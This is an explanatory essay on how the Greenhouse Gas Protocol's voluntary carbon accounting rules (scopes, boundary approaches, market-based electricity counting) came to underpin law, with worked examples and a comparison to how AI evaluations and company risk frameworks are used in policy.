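# How private carbon accounting conventions became de facto law, and lessons for AI evaluation

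## What corporate carbon accounts and AI evaluations are

A corporate carbon account is a company's annual tally of the greenhouse gases its business emits, directly or through others. Most large companies that publish one follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a set of accounting standards published since 2001 by an environmental organisation and a business association. Neither is a government body, and the standards were originally voluntary. The European Union, California and other jurisdictions have since based disclosure requirements on them. AI evaluations are procedures that measure what an AI system can do or tends to do. They are newer than carbon accounts and far less settled. AI companies write many of them, and governments already use them as policy tools.

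### The arithmetic of a carbon account

A company can measure gas directly as it leaves the chimney, but the usual method is multiplication. Staff take a record of something the company did, such as litres of diesel burnt or kilowatt-hours bought. Accountants call this activity data. They multiply it by an emission factor, which is the quantity of gas that goes with one unit of the activity. GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*, the main rulebook for whole companies (the Corporate Standard for short, last revised in 2004), has an example with a power plant and its output in megawatt-hours (MWh):

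100 MWh × 0.2 tonnes per MWh = 20 tonnes

Gases other than carbon dioxide (CO2) need one more step, because a tonne of methane, for example, warms the planet more than a tonne of CO2. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* gives the full formula as activity data times emission factor times global warming potential, which is the warming effect of a gas relative to the same mass of CO2. The result is in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, the common unit of every carbon account. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave methane a value of 28 in its Fifth Assessment Report, so a leak of half a tonne counts as 14 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

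Calculating emissions from electricity use is simple multiplication, but choosing the emission factor takes judgement. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* (2015) gives factors for each region of the American grid, currently from 2022 data. A company that uses 1,000 MWh would record about 226 tonnes of CO2 in California and about 715 on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, because Oahu's power stations emit more for each unit of electricity. But the agency also gives a second factor for California, based on the plants that run less when demand falls, and with that factor the same 1,000 MWh comes to about 479 tonnes. Both California figures are valid, since the lower one is the company's average share of the grid's emissions and the higher one estimates the emissions it would avoid by switching off.

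Conversion factors also change. According to the UK government's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026), the factor for British electricity fell by 26 per cent in a single update, which also introduced a new method. A firm that applied the official factor and used as much power as the year before would report about a quarter less in emissions from that power. Readers cannot tell from the firm's total how much of the drop comes from cleaner power and how much from the new method.

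### Countries, sites and companies

The term "carbon account" can refer to three things. A national inventory covers a country's emissions, and governments usually compile it from the top down, using national economic data, for the UN climate treaties. A facility account covers one site, such as a cement works or a refinery, and emissions trading schemes such as the European Union's work at this level. A company account covers a business wherever it operates, and includes emissions from sources the company doesn't own.

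The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys and uses. Scope 3 is all other emissions in the company's value chain, such as those from its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of what it sells.

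A case reprinted in the Corporate Standard shows how much a company's total can depend on these lines. DHL's express business in the Nordic countries reported 7,265 tonnes in Scope 1, 52 tonnes in Scope 2 and 327,634 tonnes in Scope 3. Scope 3 was so large because partner firms did nearly all of the driving. The total was about 335,000 tonnes, and leaving out Scope 3 would have reduced it to about 2 per cent of that. The 2004 edition let the company choose whether to include Scope 3.

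Because a company's account includes emissions from outside the company, several companies can count the same tonne. In the Corporate Standard's example, a power plant releases 20 tonnes, which its owner reports in Scope 1. The utility that carries the electricity also reports 20 tonnes, split between Scope 2 for the electricity lost in its wires and Scope 3 for the electricity it sells on. The final customer reports 19 tonnes in Scope 2 and may report the last one in Scope 3. If it does, the three accounts add up to 60 tonnes, while a national inventory would count 20. Under the Corporate Standard, whether double counting matters depends on how the numbers are used. It is tolerable when companies report voluntarily or want to understand their own risks, but not in national inventories, where it would distort the total. That position is reasonable in a manual for voluntary reporting, but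 harder to accept once someone else adopts the manual and decides how the numbers are used.

### Voluntary standards and de facto law

In the technical sense, a "standard" is a document from a recognised body that provides rules or guidelines for repeated use, and with which compliance is not mandatory. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) repeats this definition from the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, where the term for a document with mandatory compliance is "technical regulation". The everyday meaning of "standard" is broader and can include a legal minimum.

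The Corporate Standard fits the first description. It uses the word "shall" only for what a company must do to say that its account is in accordance with the standard. A company that makes no such statement has no obligations under the standard, and a company that makes one still does not have to send its figures to the standard's publishers.

Those publishers are the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation in Washington, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies based in Geneva. The GHG Protocol is their joint project, not a separate legal entity. Danny Cullenward, a member of the Protocol's Independent Standards Board, argues in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *From Corporate Standard to Climate Policy* that the partnership explains much of the Protocol's success, because WBCSD gave the rules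 standing among companies and WRI did the same among environmental groups and researchers.

A voluntary standard becomes de facto law when companies cannot in practice avoid it, whether or not a statute names it. Use alone is weak evidence of that. GHG Protocol's *About Us* reports that 97 per cent of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed to CDP, a non-profit platform for environmental data, used the Protocol in 2023. This suggests that companies that disclose have no serious alternative to the Protocol, but it doesn't show whether they could choose not to disclose.

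Other bodies have been making the Protocol harder to avoid. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative has validated emission targets for more than 10,000 companies. Each company first had to draw up an account by the Protocol's rules. The same plan cites more than 40 jurisdictions that are adopting, or have proposed to adopt, an international reporting standard that requires the Corporate Standard. The Protocol's vocabulary has spread even where companies have no duty to use it. The UK government publishes official tables of conversion factors arranged around Scopes 1, 2 and 3, categories taken from a private manual, so that companies can work out their emissions in each scope separately.

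### Evaluations, benchmarks and risk frameworks

AI has no single rulebook of this kind. It has several sorts of document and test, which public debate often runs together.

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay on how companies and officials use AI evaluations in policy, describes an evaluation as applying a metric to a system's performance on a specified task, usually over a specified set of data. For example, before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, releases a model, it uses human and automatic tests to check whether the model follows the company's safety policies.

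A benchmark is a shared task on which many systems compete, so that anyone can compare the scores. For example, researchers give different language models the same questions from medical licensing exams and compare the share of correct answers. An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of such tests with scoring rules. One example is the LLM Safety Leaderboard, which launched in January 2024 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It ranks language models in categories that include fairness, privacy and non-toxicity.

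An AI risk framework is a document in which a developer states which risks it assesses, at what levels it must act, and what it then does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; version 2.1 dates from March 2025. Evaluation results determine which actions such a policy requires. The Corporate Standard, by contrast, has a chapter of guidance on setting targets but does not require a company to act when its total emissions pass a given level.

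Carbon accounts and AI evaluations both produce a clean number that depends on choices most readers never see. These choices are the emission factor and the boundary in a carbon account, and the task, data and metric in an AI evaluation. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, passed the bar exam, and point out that a lawyer's work is different from the exam. A tonne of CO2 exists outside the account, but "fairness" on a leaderboard has no unit of its own, so the score is only as good as the argument that the test measures fairness.

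Abdu and Jacobs take the point further, using the definition of a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They stress that a standard is technical, that it rests on consensus, and that the consensus comes from experts in the field, often through a recognised body. Many AI evaluations are technical but lack this consensus. Abdu and Jacobs argue that calling them standards gives company tests an authority they have not earned through any process of agreement, and moves decisions from specialists in consumer protection or civil rights to specialists in AI. They also concede that standards and evaluations have a long common history in other technical fields, so they object more to the unearned authority than to the word.

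On this measure, the GHG Protocol was more fully a standard than most AI tests are. Companies, environmental groups and public agencies spent two years on the 2004 revision. The contrast shouldn't be overstated, though, because Cullenward's impression is that the process was fairly informal until the Protocol set up new governing bodies in the last few years. A company's risk framework is even less of a standard than those tests, because one firm writes it for itself.

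### Private documents and voluntary public ones

"Voluntary" describes whether a document is binding, not who wrote it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, is as voluntary as the Corporate Standard. But NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, answers to the executive branch, and receives its funding from Congress.

This matters once a law refers to such a document. Legislators who cite the NIST framework rely on another part of government, while those who cite the Corporate Standard or a company's own safety policy rely on people whom voters cannot remove and ministers cannot instruct. Public authorship also has problems, because a government can redirect its own agencies in a way it cannot redirect WRI. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,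 with a new emphasis on innovation, and needed only an announcement to do so.

Companies use the two kinds together. A company in Manchester, for example, follows private rules on what to count and multiplies by public emission factors. Anyone who asks whether "the standard" has become law therefore has to say whether they mean the rules or the factors.

### From a measuring convention to a legal duty

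A convention made for one purpose can later be used to define a legal duty. The Corporate Standard's stated aims were mostly managerial: to help companies draw up a fair account of their emissions, make the work cheaper, and inform their strategy. It also anticipated mandatory reporting and invited policymakers to borrow the relevant parts, so its later use in law was no accident. But it could not settle in advance whether rules that left so much room for choice would suit a duty backed by penalties.

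According to Cullenward, the Protocol appeals to regulators because adopting it saves an agency the resources needed to build an accounting system from scratch, a job that might take 20 years. An agency that has to define a "dangerous" or "fair" AI model faces the same temptation, with less time and fewer agreed methods. Whether AI tests and company frameworks will become law as the scopes did is an open question, and the carbon record is a good place to look for an answer because it is long and well documented. The first edition of the Corporate Standard is 25 years old. Version 3.0 is being prepared with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so researchers can also watch what happens when a standard-setter tries to change a standard that legislators have already built on. But this is a single case, and people study it because the standard succeeded. Any estimate of how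 often private standards become law would also have to count those that no legislator adopted.

The rules are also still disputed. Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard*, reduces the dispute to who is responsible for each ton. On 9 November 2026 a US federal appeals court partly answered that question for California, whose climate disclosure law covers companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the judges let the state require figures for a company's own emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy it buys (Scope 2), but not for the rest of its value chain (Scope 3). The court based the split on constitutional free speech grounds, but it falls exactly on a boundary that WRI and WBCSD had drawn. The ruling is preliminary. According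 to *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be cut out of the statute. If it cannot, the note adds, California will probably lose the power to enforce the other two scopes as well.

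## How two private organisations came to write the carbon accounting rules

WRI and WBCSD began writing carbon accounting rules for companies in the late 1990s, although no government had asked them to. They brought in large companies and public officials, and in 2001 published a rulebook that many others chose to follow. Political scientists call this private authority, meaning that a non-state body makes rules that others follow even though it cannot compel them to.

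### Delegated and entrepreneurial authority

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2013), Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, describes two ways private bodies can gain such authority. The authority is delegated when states hand a task to a private body. Her climate example is the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty in which governments rely on private auditors to check carbon offset projects. Delegation of this kind has had a small but steady place in environmental treaties for fifty years, mostly in carrying out what states had already agreed. Authority is entrepreneurial when no state has delegated the task and the private body has to persuade others to adopt its rules.

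A state that delegates rule-writing to a private body can set the terms in advance. If it instead turns a finished private standard into law, it also adopts the aims and compromises of the people who wrote it.

Green's *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* (2010) uses the GHG Protocol as its test case for the entrepreneurial form of private authority. Her threshold is low, since she counts any case where an actor defers to private rules without coercion. Green answers the objection that companies would have measured their emissions anyway by arguing that adoption takes work: a company has to choose its boundaries, set a baseline and collect data from all its operations. That work shows the companies were serious, but not that they would have measured differently without the Protocol.

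The cement maker Holcim is better evidence. In 1999 it surveyed its holdings and found seven methods in use, which gave widely different results for the same activities. It joined the WRI and WBCSD project, contributed its early work, and then pressed other cement companies to use the resulting tool. Some Asian firms resisted because they already had working systems, but agreed after long discussion and pressure from their peers. Holcim's head of climate protection estimated that the tool eventually covered nearly all cement production in the United States and the EU, and about 65 per cent worldwide outside China. He had promoted the tool himself, so his figures may be too high, but firms that gave up a working system did change their behaviour.

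### From BP's inventory to a published standard

In the mid-1990s governments had guidelines for measuring national emissions and some rudimentary ones for offset projects, but companies had almost none for measuring their own emissions. In 1997 BP announced that it would cut its emissions to 10 per cent below their 1990 level by 2010, with the help of an internal trading scheme. To run the scheme it had to measure its emissions, and it had no uniform method for doing so. Its staff wrote a reporting protocol within months, and by the end of the year they had inventories for 1990 and for 1994 to 1996.

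In October 1998 BP, General Motors, the agricultural company Monsanto and the World Resources Institute (WRI) published a joint agenda. WRI's *Safe climate, sound business* summarises it as a case for early action through flexible, market-oriented policies. The partners also called on businesses to measure and openly report their emissions, and promised to develop a common protocol for doing so. The call for a shared measure therefore came from organisations that already favoured a kind of climate policy that would need company data.

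WBCSD was planning something similar. In a history published by the World Resources Institute, David Moorcroft, then WBCSD's climate and energy director, recalls that industry and environmental groups were stuck attacking each other. He and WRI's Janet Ranganathan met in a pub and agreed that measurement was something tangible they could work on together. The GHG Protocol's own history dates the agreement to late 1997, while Green places the talks after the 1998 agenda. Either way, the two organisations joined forces before they had published anything, so companies never had to choose between a business standard and an environmentalist one.

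The team invited future users to help write the standard because, as Ranganathan told the World Resources Institute, "A standard only becomes a standard if it's widely used." One of the harder disputes was whether a company should be responsible for emissions from only its own operations or from its whole value chain. The compromise was to divide emissions into three scopes and leave Scope 3 voluntary.

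Green gives several reasons why the coalition stayed together. Participants felt that the group took every view seriously. Most early participants came from organisations that wanted to lead on climate change, and they took part as individuals rather than as delegates. Companies could also leave out non-essential parts of the rules they disliked, so each disagreement mattered less. This flexibility made agreement easier, but it also made companies' accounts harder to compare later.

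Companies then tested a draft on their own operations. World Resources Institute and WBCSD's *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, the 2004 edition of the Corporate Standard, has 25 entries in its list of testers, including BP, Ford, IBM, Volkswagen, Tokyo Electric Power, two Indian cement makers and a group of small and medium-sized German firms. The tests exposed faults in the draft and gave the standard its first users.

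The first edition came out in September 2001 and, by Green's count, named over 300 contributors from some 200 organisations. FMLink's *WRI, WBCSD release new reporting standard for greenhouse gas emissions* (2001) put the number above 350, and a WBCSD press release (2004) gave a figure of over 500 experts by the time of the revised edition. These totals show how many people had some stake in the result, but not how much each of them contributed.

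The 2004 revision took two years but made only modest changes. The World Resources Institute and WBCSD added a chapter on emission targets and moved electricity that a company buys for resale from Scope 2 to Scope 3, so that two companies would not count the same emissions in the same scope. They expected most companies' results to stay the same. So the basic design that legislators later adopted was in place by 2001, when hardly any company was required to use it.

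### Why companies wanted common rules

Green explains the Protocol's rise through supply and demand. On the demand side, she finds three benefits for users. The most practical was lower transaction costs, meaning the time and money an organisation would otherwise spend working out a method and agreeing it with others. The Protocol came with worksheets, a how-to guide and technical support, and as more companies used it, each ran less risk of having to switch to another method later.

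Companies also hoped for a first-mover advantage. An early user could get used to managing its emissions before any law required it, and establish a credible baseline so that a future regulator would credit it for cuts it had already made. It could also influence the rules. Moorcroft told Green that businesses that left the job to regulators would be "stuck with whatever comes out", and that it was "much easier to influence regulation at the early stages" than to undo a finished proposal. A former Ford manager said the company expected carbon regulation and wanted to reduce its exposure and help shape the rules.

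The remaining benefit was reputation. Shell, for example, had suffered bad publicity over its operations in Nigeria and its disused oil storage platform, the Brent Spar, and wanted the public to see it as helping to solve shared problems.

Green held these interviews in 2008 and 2009, about a decade after the events, and mostly with people who had built or promoted the Protocol. *An Overview of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Inventory Issues* (Loreti, Wescott and Isenberg, 2000) had already recorded much the same motives among companies surveyed before the first edition appeared. They wanted to prepare for uncertain future rules, claim credit for early cuts and save on energy. Those answers can't be due to hindsight, but they may reflect partiality, because the consultancy that wrote the report and the Pew Center, which commissioned it, both took part in the WRI and WBCSD project.

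Participants disagree about which motive mattered most. Green says it was the threat of regulation. Cynthia Cummis, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who later joined the Protocol team, told the World Resources Institute that it was "all about brand reputation", and remembered little pressure from politicians or investors in the late 1990s. Ranganathan, in the same history, says companies knew that regulation was coming. Both could be right if companies expected regulation eventually but did not yet feel pressure from it. Cullenward, in his interview with the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, says that a company took a risk if it disclosed its emissions by its own method, and that shared rules gave it a kind of permission. Companies that were unenthusiastic about climate policy could use the same rules just to prepare for it.

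The interviews show that companies wanted to influence later law, but not whether they obtained weaker rules. Green thinks they did not, and describes the result as regulation in the common interest. But she infers this from the mix of participants and their commitment to a workable standard, without comparing what companies asked for with what the final text required.

### Why governments left the work to others

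Green attributes the role of private organisations in meeting this demand partly to a dispute among rich countries. In the Kyoto negotiations, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and several others wanted countries to be free to meet their targets by buying and selling emission allowances. The EU feared that countries would buy allowances instead of cutting emissions at home. The 1997 treaty created trading mechanisms but left open how they would work, and the impasse lasted until the EU softened its position in 2001. Company emissions accounts looked like a first step towards trading, so the dispute kept them off the agenda too.

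The secretariat of the UN climate convention was the obvious public body to write the rules, but it had neither the mandate nor the staff. As late as 2001 it employed 58 professionals, and in the early days only two of them worked on the Clean Development Mechanism. The GHG Protocol had a project team of 22, plus hundreds of contributors. Green adds that in any case of private authority, the expertise must already exist outside government. A few companies and environmental groups had that expertise, and WRI and WBCSD were the first to bring it together.

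This account fits the climate secretariat well, but another UN body published a method for companies a year before the Protocol came out. *The GHG Indicator* (Thomas, Tennant and Rolls, 2000), written for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set out guidelines for combining an organisation's emissions into a single figure. The idea came from a private British investor, National Provident Institution, which began the work in May 1997 with Imperial College London, where Thomas did the research for a master's degree. UNEP hosted the review and published the result, with a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' alone.

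The indicator had a promising start. Britain's environment department adapted it for domestic use, and edie's *First national guidelines for company greenhouse gas reporting* described the British version as the first national guidelines to follow UNEP's model. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development agreed to promote it in Eastern Europe. UNEP's executive director urged other governments to copy the British.

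Even so, few organisations used the method. Mark Radka of UNEP told Green that it was a simpler tool for small and medium-sized firms, and one of its creators admitted that UNEP had never publicised it widely and did little to update it. Green suspects that it was a failed attempt at a standard. There is some support for this in the text, where Thomas and colleagues offered the method to companies of every size, up to the parent company of a group. But they described it as a core part of the broadest of three levels that WRI and WBCSD were then planning for their protocol, rather than as a rival to it, and UNEP staff, including Radka, later contributed to the Corporate Standard.

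The indicator's design probably hurt it as well. A single figure cannot separate a company's own emissions from those of its suppliers. Thomas and colleagues also encouraged users to substitute better methods where they knew of any, which is sensible advice for an internal tool but makes companies harder to compare. Britain, the indicator's most important user, soon relied heavily on the Protocol for the electricity and joint venture rules in its emissions trading scheme. Green's claim that public bodies could not do the job is therefore somewhat too broad, since one of them did supply a method, but that body lacked the staff to maintain it and a large group of users with a reason to spread it.

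ISO posed a more serious challenge when it proposed its own method after 2001. Two participants blamed the oil and gas industry, which disliked a scheme written without its input, while Moorcroft blamed ISO's defensiveness. After about five years of negotiation, ISO adopted a standard, ISO 14064-1, that was almost identical to the Protocol except that it required outside verification. Green had no access to ISO's meeting records, so this version of events comes from the Protocol's side, but it is clear that ISO went from a potential competitor to another channel for the same rules.

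### Who adopted the Protocol, and why carbon markets mostly did not

Counting the Protocol's users was difficult from the start. Green tried to find out how many emissions registries (programmes that collect company reports without trading allowances) followed it. She started with the users listed on the Protocol's website, added others from web searches and published references, and checked with staff at the Protocol and at the registries. She left out programmes that described themselves only as "compatible". Almost every registry in her set used the Protocol, recommended it, had based a method on it or described its own method as consistent with it. She names about 25 major programmes.

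Green admits that starting from the Protocol's own list could inflate the result. Her test for adoption is also broad, because it counts registries that only recommend the Protocol. Not all the adoptions were independent. The Climate Registry, a large North American programme, drew on four sources, all of which traced back to the Protocol.

Figures for individual companies run from the 2004 edition to the present:

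| Year | Companies using the Protocol | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Over 150, including industry associations | WBCSD |
| 2009 | 18% of the US Fortune 100 and 12% of the Global Fortune 100 | Green |
| 2009 | Over half of the companies reporting to CDP | Green |
| 2012 | 81% of the Global 500, in reports to CDP | World Resources Institute |
| 2023 | 97% of the S&P 500 companies that disclosed to CDP | GHG Protocol |

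Use clearly grew, but these figures are not directly comparable. The Fortune percentages cover only companies that appeared on the Protocol's website, so they are probably too low. The 2012 figure is a share of all Global 500 companies, while the 2023 figure leaves out companies that disclosed nothing. CDP also strongly recommended the Protocol, so its figures partly reflect its own influence on the companies that reported to it.

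Emissions trading is the exception. Of the seven schemes that Green found in operation, only the Chicago Climate Exchange used the Protocol. Companies joined the exchange voluntarily, but its targets were binding on members. Traders there exchanged 69 million tonnes in 2008, compared with 3,093 million in the EU scheme. In 2004, WBCSD had listed the British, Chicago and EU schemes among those that had based their measurement and reporting guidelines on the Protocol. But in a note in the Corporate Standard, World Resources Institute and WBCSD explain that schemes working at the level of facilities mainly use the Protocol's calculation tools. Such a scheme can use the Protocol's formula for emissions from burning coal without adopting its rules about what belongs to a company.

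Most schemes measured emissions by facility because a carbon market needs each tonne to have one owner. Company accounts allow double counting, which in a market would inflate the total or let two companies claim the same reduction. A regulator who measures at the chimney can tie the gas to whoever runs the plant. WRI and WBCSD had expected in their first edition that compulsory schemes would focus on emissions at the point of release. The Chicago exchange could tolerate some double counting because it had no mandate to cover all emissions.

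Green argues that one in seven is a misleading rate, because designers first decide whether to measure countries, companies or facilities, and only then look for a standard. Only one scheme chose companies, and it used the Protocol. This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the low count as a rejection of the Protocol's quality. But the choice of what to measure was also a judgement about where company accounts are good enough. When a tonne had a price and a legal owner, governments preferred a unit they could measure without deciding where a company's boundaries lie. The Protocol's boundaries entered law mainly through disclosure rules, under which a company publishes a figure without paying for each tonne.

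### The EPA's part in a private standard

Public officials were so involved in developing the Protocol that calling it "private" needs justification. The EPA took part in early consultations and became a major funder in 2001. It then adopted the whole standard for Climate Leaders, its voluntary reporting programme. In the 2004 edition, World Resources Institute and WBCSD list 17 people in the revision working group, five of them from the EPA, the Australian and Canadian governments or the UN climate secretariat. They also list another 26 EPA staff as contributors. The US Agency for International Development also provided funding, as did foundations and companies such as BP, Shell and Texaco.

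The authority was still entrepreneurial by Green's definition, because no state had transferred any power to WRI or WBCSD beforehand. The EPA came to them because it had no suitable method. The US Department of Energy's existing guidelines dealt with projects, and the EPA wanted something multinational companies could use in every country. The director of Climate Leaders told Green that "it just made sense" to use the Protocol.

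But that definition concerns where the rules came from, and the EPA also had a large influence on whether companies followed them. By Green's own account, its involvement reassured companies that the US government would take the rules seriously, and made a competing standard less worthwhile. Companies therefore deferred to WRI and WBCSD partly because they saw the EPA as a likely future regulator. It is impossible to tell how much this mattered, because no comparable standard lacked such backing. The Protocol is best described as private in origin and publicly sponsored by the time it was published.

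An EPA official, whom Green does not name, said that working with WRI "gave them cover" to advance an agenda at odds with the views of the Bush administration, which had turned away from the Kyoto treaty. The EPA thus helped write rules that others would later use to regulate company emissions, which the administration itself would not do.

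## What the three scopes count and what they leave to choice

Before calculating its emissions, a company that follows the GHG Protocol must decide which joint ventures and part-owned subsidiaries to count, how much of its value chain to include, and which emission factor to use for its electricity. Two companies with identical operations can make different choices, both comply with the rules, and publish totals that are several times apart. Companies had good reasons to want this freedom, but it limits how others can use their figures.

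### Which operations belong to the company

The organisational boundary determines which operations a company counts as its own. The GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard offers three approaches to setting this boundary. They all give the same answer if the company wholly owns everything it runs, but can differ if its holdings are more complicated.

Under equity share, a company counts a percentage of each operation's emissions equal to its economic interest, which is its share of the operation's risks and rewards. This normally equals its percentage ownership, but where the two differ, the company uses its economic interest.

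A company using the financial control approach counts all of an operation's emissions if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies for its own economic benefit, and none if it can't. If partners hold financial control jointly, each counts its equity share of the emissions.

Under operational control, a company counts all of a site's emissions if it or one of its subsidiaries has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies there. This is usually the firm that holds the operating licence.

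A company does not always control the ventures in which it owns a majority. In the Corporate Standard's example, a fictional group called Holland Industries owns 43 per cent of one joint venture and 56 per cent of another, but controls only the first. Under either control approach, it counts all of the first venture's emissions and none of the second's.

The choice matters most in oil and gas, where a firm can run a venture while owning less than half of it. At the time of the 2004 edition, BP reported by equity share to stay close to its financial accounts. Shell reported by operational control, which matched its internal environmental rules and gave it data it considered reliable. Both reasons are sensible, but the two totals were not directly comparable, because BP counted its share of each venture's emissions while Shell counted all the emissions from the ventures it ran.

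GHG Protocol did not recommend any of the approaches for voluntary public reports. It encouraged companies to prepare figures by both equity share and control, but from 2004 it allowed them to use just one, on the grounds that not every company needed both for its business goals.

### What goes into each scope

The scopes depend on the organisational boundary, because a source's emissions count as direct only if the source lies inside it. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, including those from boilers, vehicles, chemical processes and leaks. A company that generates electricity and sells some of it cannot subtract the emissions from generating the part it sells. Companies report CO2 from burning biomass separately, outside the scopes, so a factory that switches from gas to wood pellets reports lower Scope 1 emissions even though it still emits CO2.

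Scope 2 emissions occur at someone else's power station, but the company can reduce them by using less energy.

Under the Corporate Standard alone, a company may report any part of Scope 3 it likes, or none. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, a supplement from 2011, is stricter. Companies that say they conform to it must report Scope 3 in 15 categories:

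| No. | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchased goods and services | Production of what the company buys, from raw material to delivery |
| 2 | Capital goods | The same for machinery, buildings and vehicles |
| 3 | Fuel- and energy-related activities | Extraction and transport of fuels, and power lost in the grid |
| 4 | Upstream transportation and distribution | Haulage from direct suppliers, and other haulage the company pays for |
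| 5 | Waste generated in operations | Other firms' treatment of the company's waste |
| 6 | Business travel | Staff journeys in vehicles the company does not own or operate |
| 7 | Employee commuting | Journeys between home and work |
| 8 | Upstream leased assets | Assets the company rents from others, if outside Scopes 1 and 2 |
| 9 | Downstream transportation and distribution | Haulage, storage and retail of its products that others pay for |
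| 10 | Processing of sold products | Other manufacturers' work on its unfinished goods |
| 11 | Use of sold products | Energy use and gas releases over the products' expected lifetime |
| 12 | End-of-life treatment of sold products | Disposal of the products |
| 13 | Downstream leased assets | Assets the company owns and rents to others |
| 14 | Franchises | Operations of its franchisees |
| 15 | Investments | Operations it finances or partly owns, if outside Scopes 1 and 2 |

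Scope 3 categories 1 to 8 are upstream and mostly cover emissions from what the company buys, while categories 9 to 15 are downstream and mostly cover emissions from what it sells. Each category has a minimum boundary so that a company doesn't have to trace its suppliers' suppliers indefinitely. A company may leave out activities within that minimum if it discloses and justifies the omission.

The categories also cover different periods. A company that builds a factory reports all the emissions from making the building materials and machinery in the year it acquires them, without spreading them over later years. For products it sells, a company reports emissions that have not happened yet. The Corporate Standard describes a motor drive that its maker, the engineering company ABB, assumes will run for 15 years. If ABB sold one in 2026, its Scope 3 figure for 2026 would include emissions from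 electricity that the customer will use until about 2041. A Scope 3 total is therefore an estimate of the emissions that a year's business leads to, rather than the emissions that reached the atmosphere in that year.

### Two ways to count electricity

No company can tell which power station supplied its electricity, because the grid mixes the output of all of them. Companies have traditionally estimated these emissions with the location-based method, multiplying their consumption by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity.

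Under the market-based method, the company instead uses the emission factor of a generator it has a contract with. Often the contract is only for a certificate. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it feeds into the grid, and may sell the certificate separately from the power. The buyer can then count one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as free of emissions, although the physical supply of electricity does not change.

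Everyone without a certificate should use the emission factor for the residual mix, which is the electricity nobody has claimed, so that two companies don't claim the same wind farm's output. Suppose a grid emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh on average, and certificate buyers claim a fifth of its output, all of it renewable. The other four-fifths accounts for all the emissions, so its factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 tonnes per MWh.

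The GHG Protocol endorsed both methods in its 2015 Scope 2 Guidance. *Creative accounting* (Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui, 2018) explains that the guidance requires companies to report both figures but lets them choose one for tracking their targets and reporting to customers. The guidance sets few conditions on certificates. The buyer need not have caused any renewable generation, according to the University of Edinburgh Business School (2025). The guidance also suggests matching certificates to consumption by year, and it lets companies buy them across areas larger than those in which electricity is normally traded.

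### One company, four totals

A hypothetical company illustrates how much these choices matter. It emits 10,000 tonnes from its own sites. It also owns 40 per cent of a plant that emits 60,000 tonnes, but another firm runs the plant. It buys 100,000 MWh of electricity from a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and holds certificates for 90,000 MWh. The residual mix, which applies to the other 10,000 MWh, is 0.5 tonnes per MWh.

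With equity share and the location-based method, its Scope 1 and 2 emissions are:

10,000 + (40% × 60,000) + (100,000 × 0.4) = 10,000 + 24,000 + 40,000 = 74,000 tonnes

With operational control and the market-based method, they are:

10,000 + 0 + (90,000 × 0) + (10,000 × 0.5) = 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tonnes

The other two combinations fall in between:

| | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
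| Equity share | 74,000 t | 39,000 t |
| Operational control | 50,000 t | 15,000 t |

The highest total is almost five times the lowest, although the company's operations are the same in all four. The choice of boundary accounts for 24,000 tonnes of the difference and the choice of electricity method for 35,000.

Under the financial control approach, how much of the plant's emissions the company counted would depend on the partners' agreement. The company would count nothing if it had no financial control, 24,000 tonnes if it shared control in an unincorporated joint venture, and all 60,000 if it had control despite owning only 40 per cent.

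If the company uses operational control and also follows the Scope 3 standard, its share of the plant's emissions appears in category 15, and the total across all three scopes is the same under either boundary. But if the company reports only Scopes 1 and 2, the 24,000 tonnes are missing from its account. This could matter in California if the state lets companies choose their boundary, because for now the state may require Scopes 1 and 2 but not Scope 3.

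The 35,000 tonnes do not reappear in any other category. The company must also publish the location-based figure, so a reader of the full report can find the gap. Someone who sees only the company's progress towards its target may not know about it.

### Whether certificates reduce emissions

Few people would object to the lower figure if buying certificates led to more renewable power, but Brander and colleagues argue that it very rarely does. Because of subsidies, old renewable plants and the falling cost of new ones, there is already far more renewable electricity than certificate buyers want to claim. Until demand for certificates exceeds that supply, buying one only determines who can claim power that would have been generated anyway.

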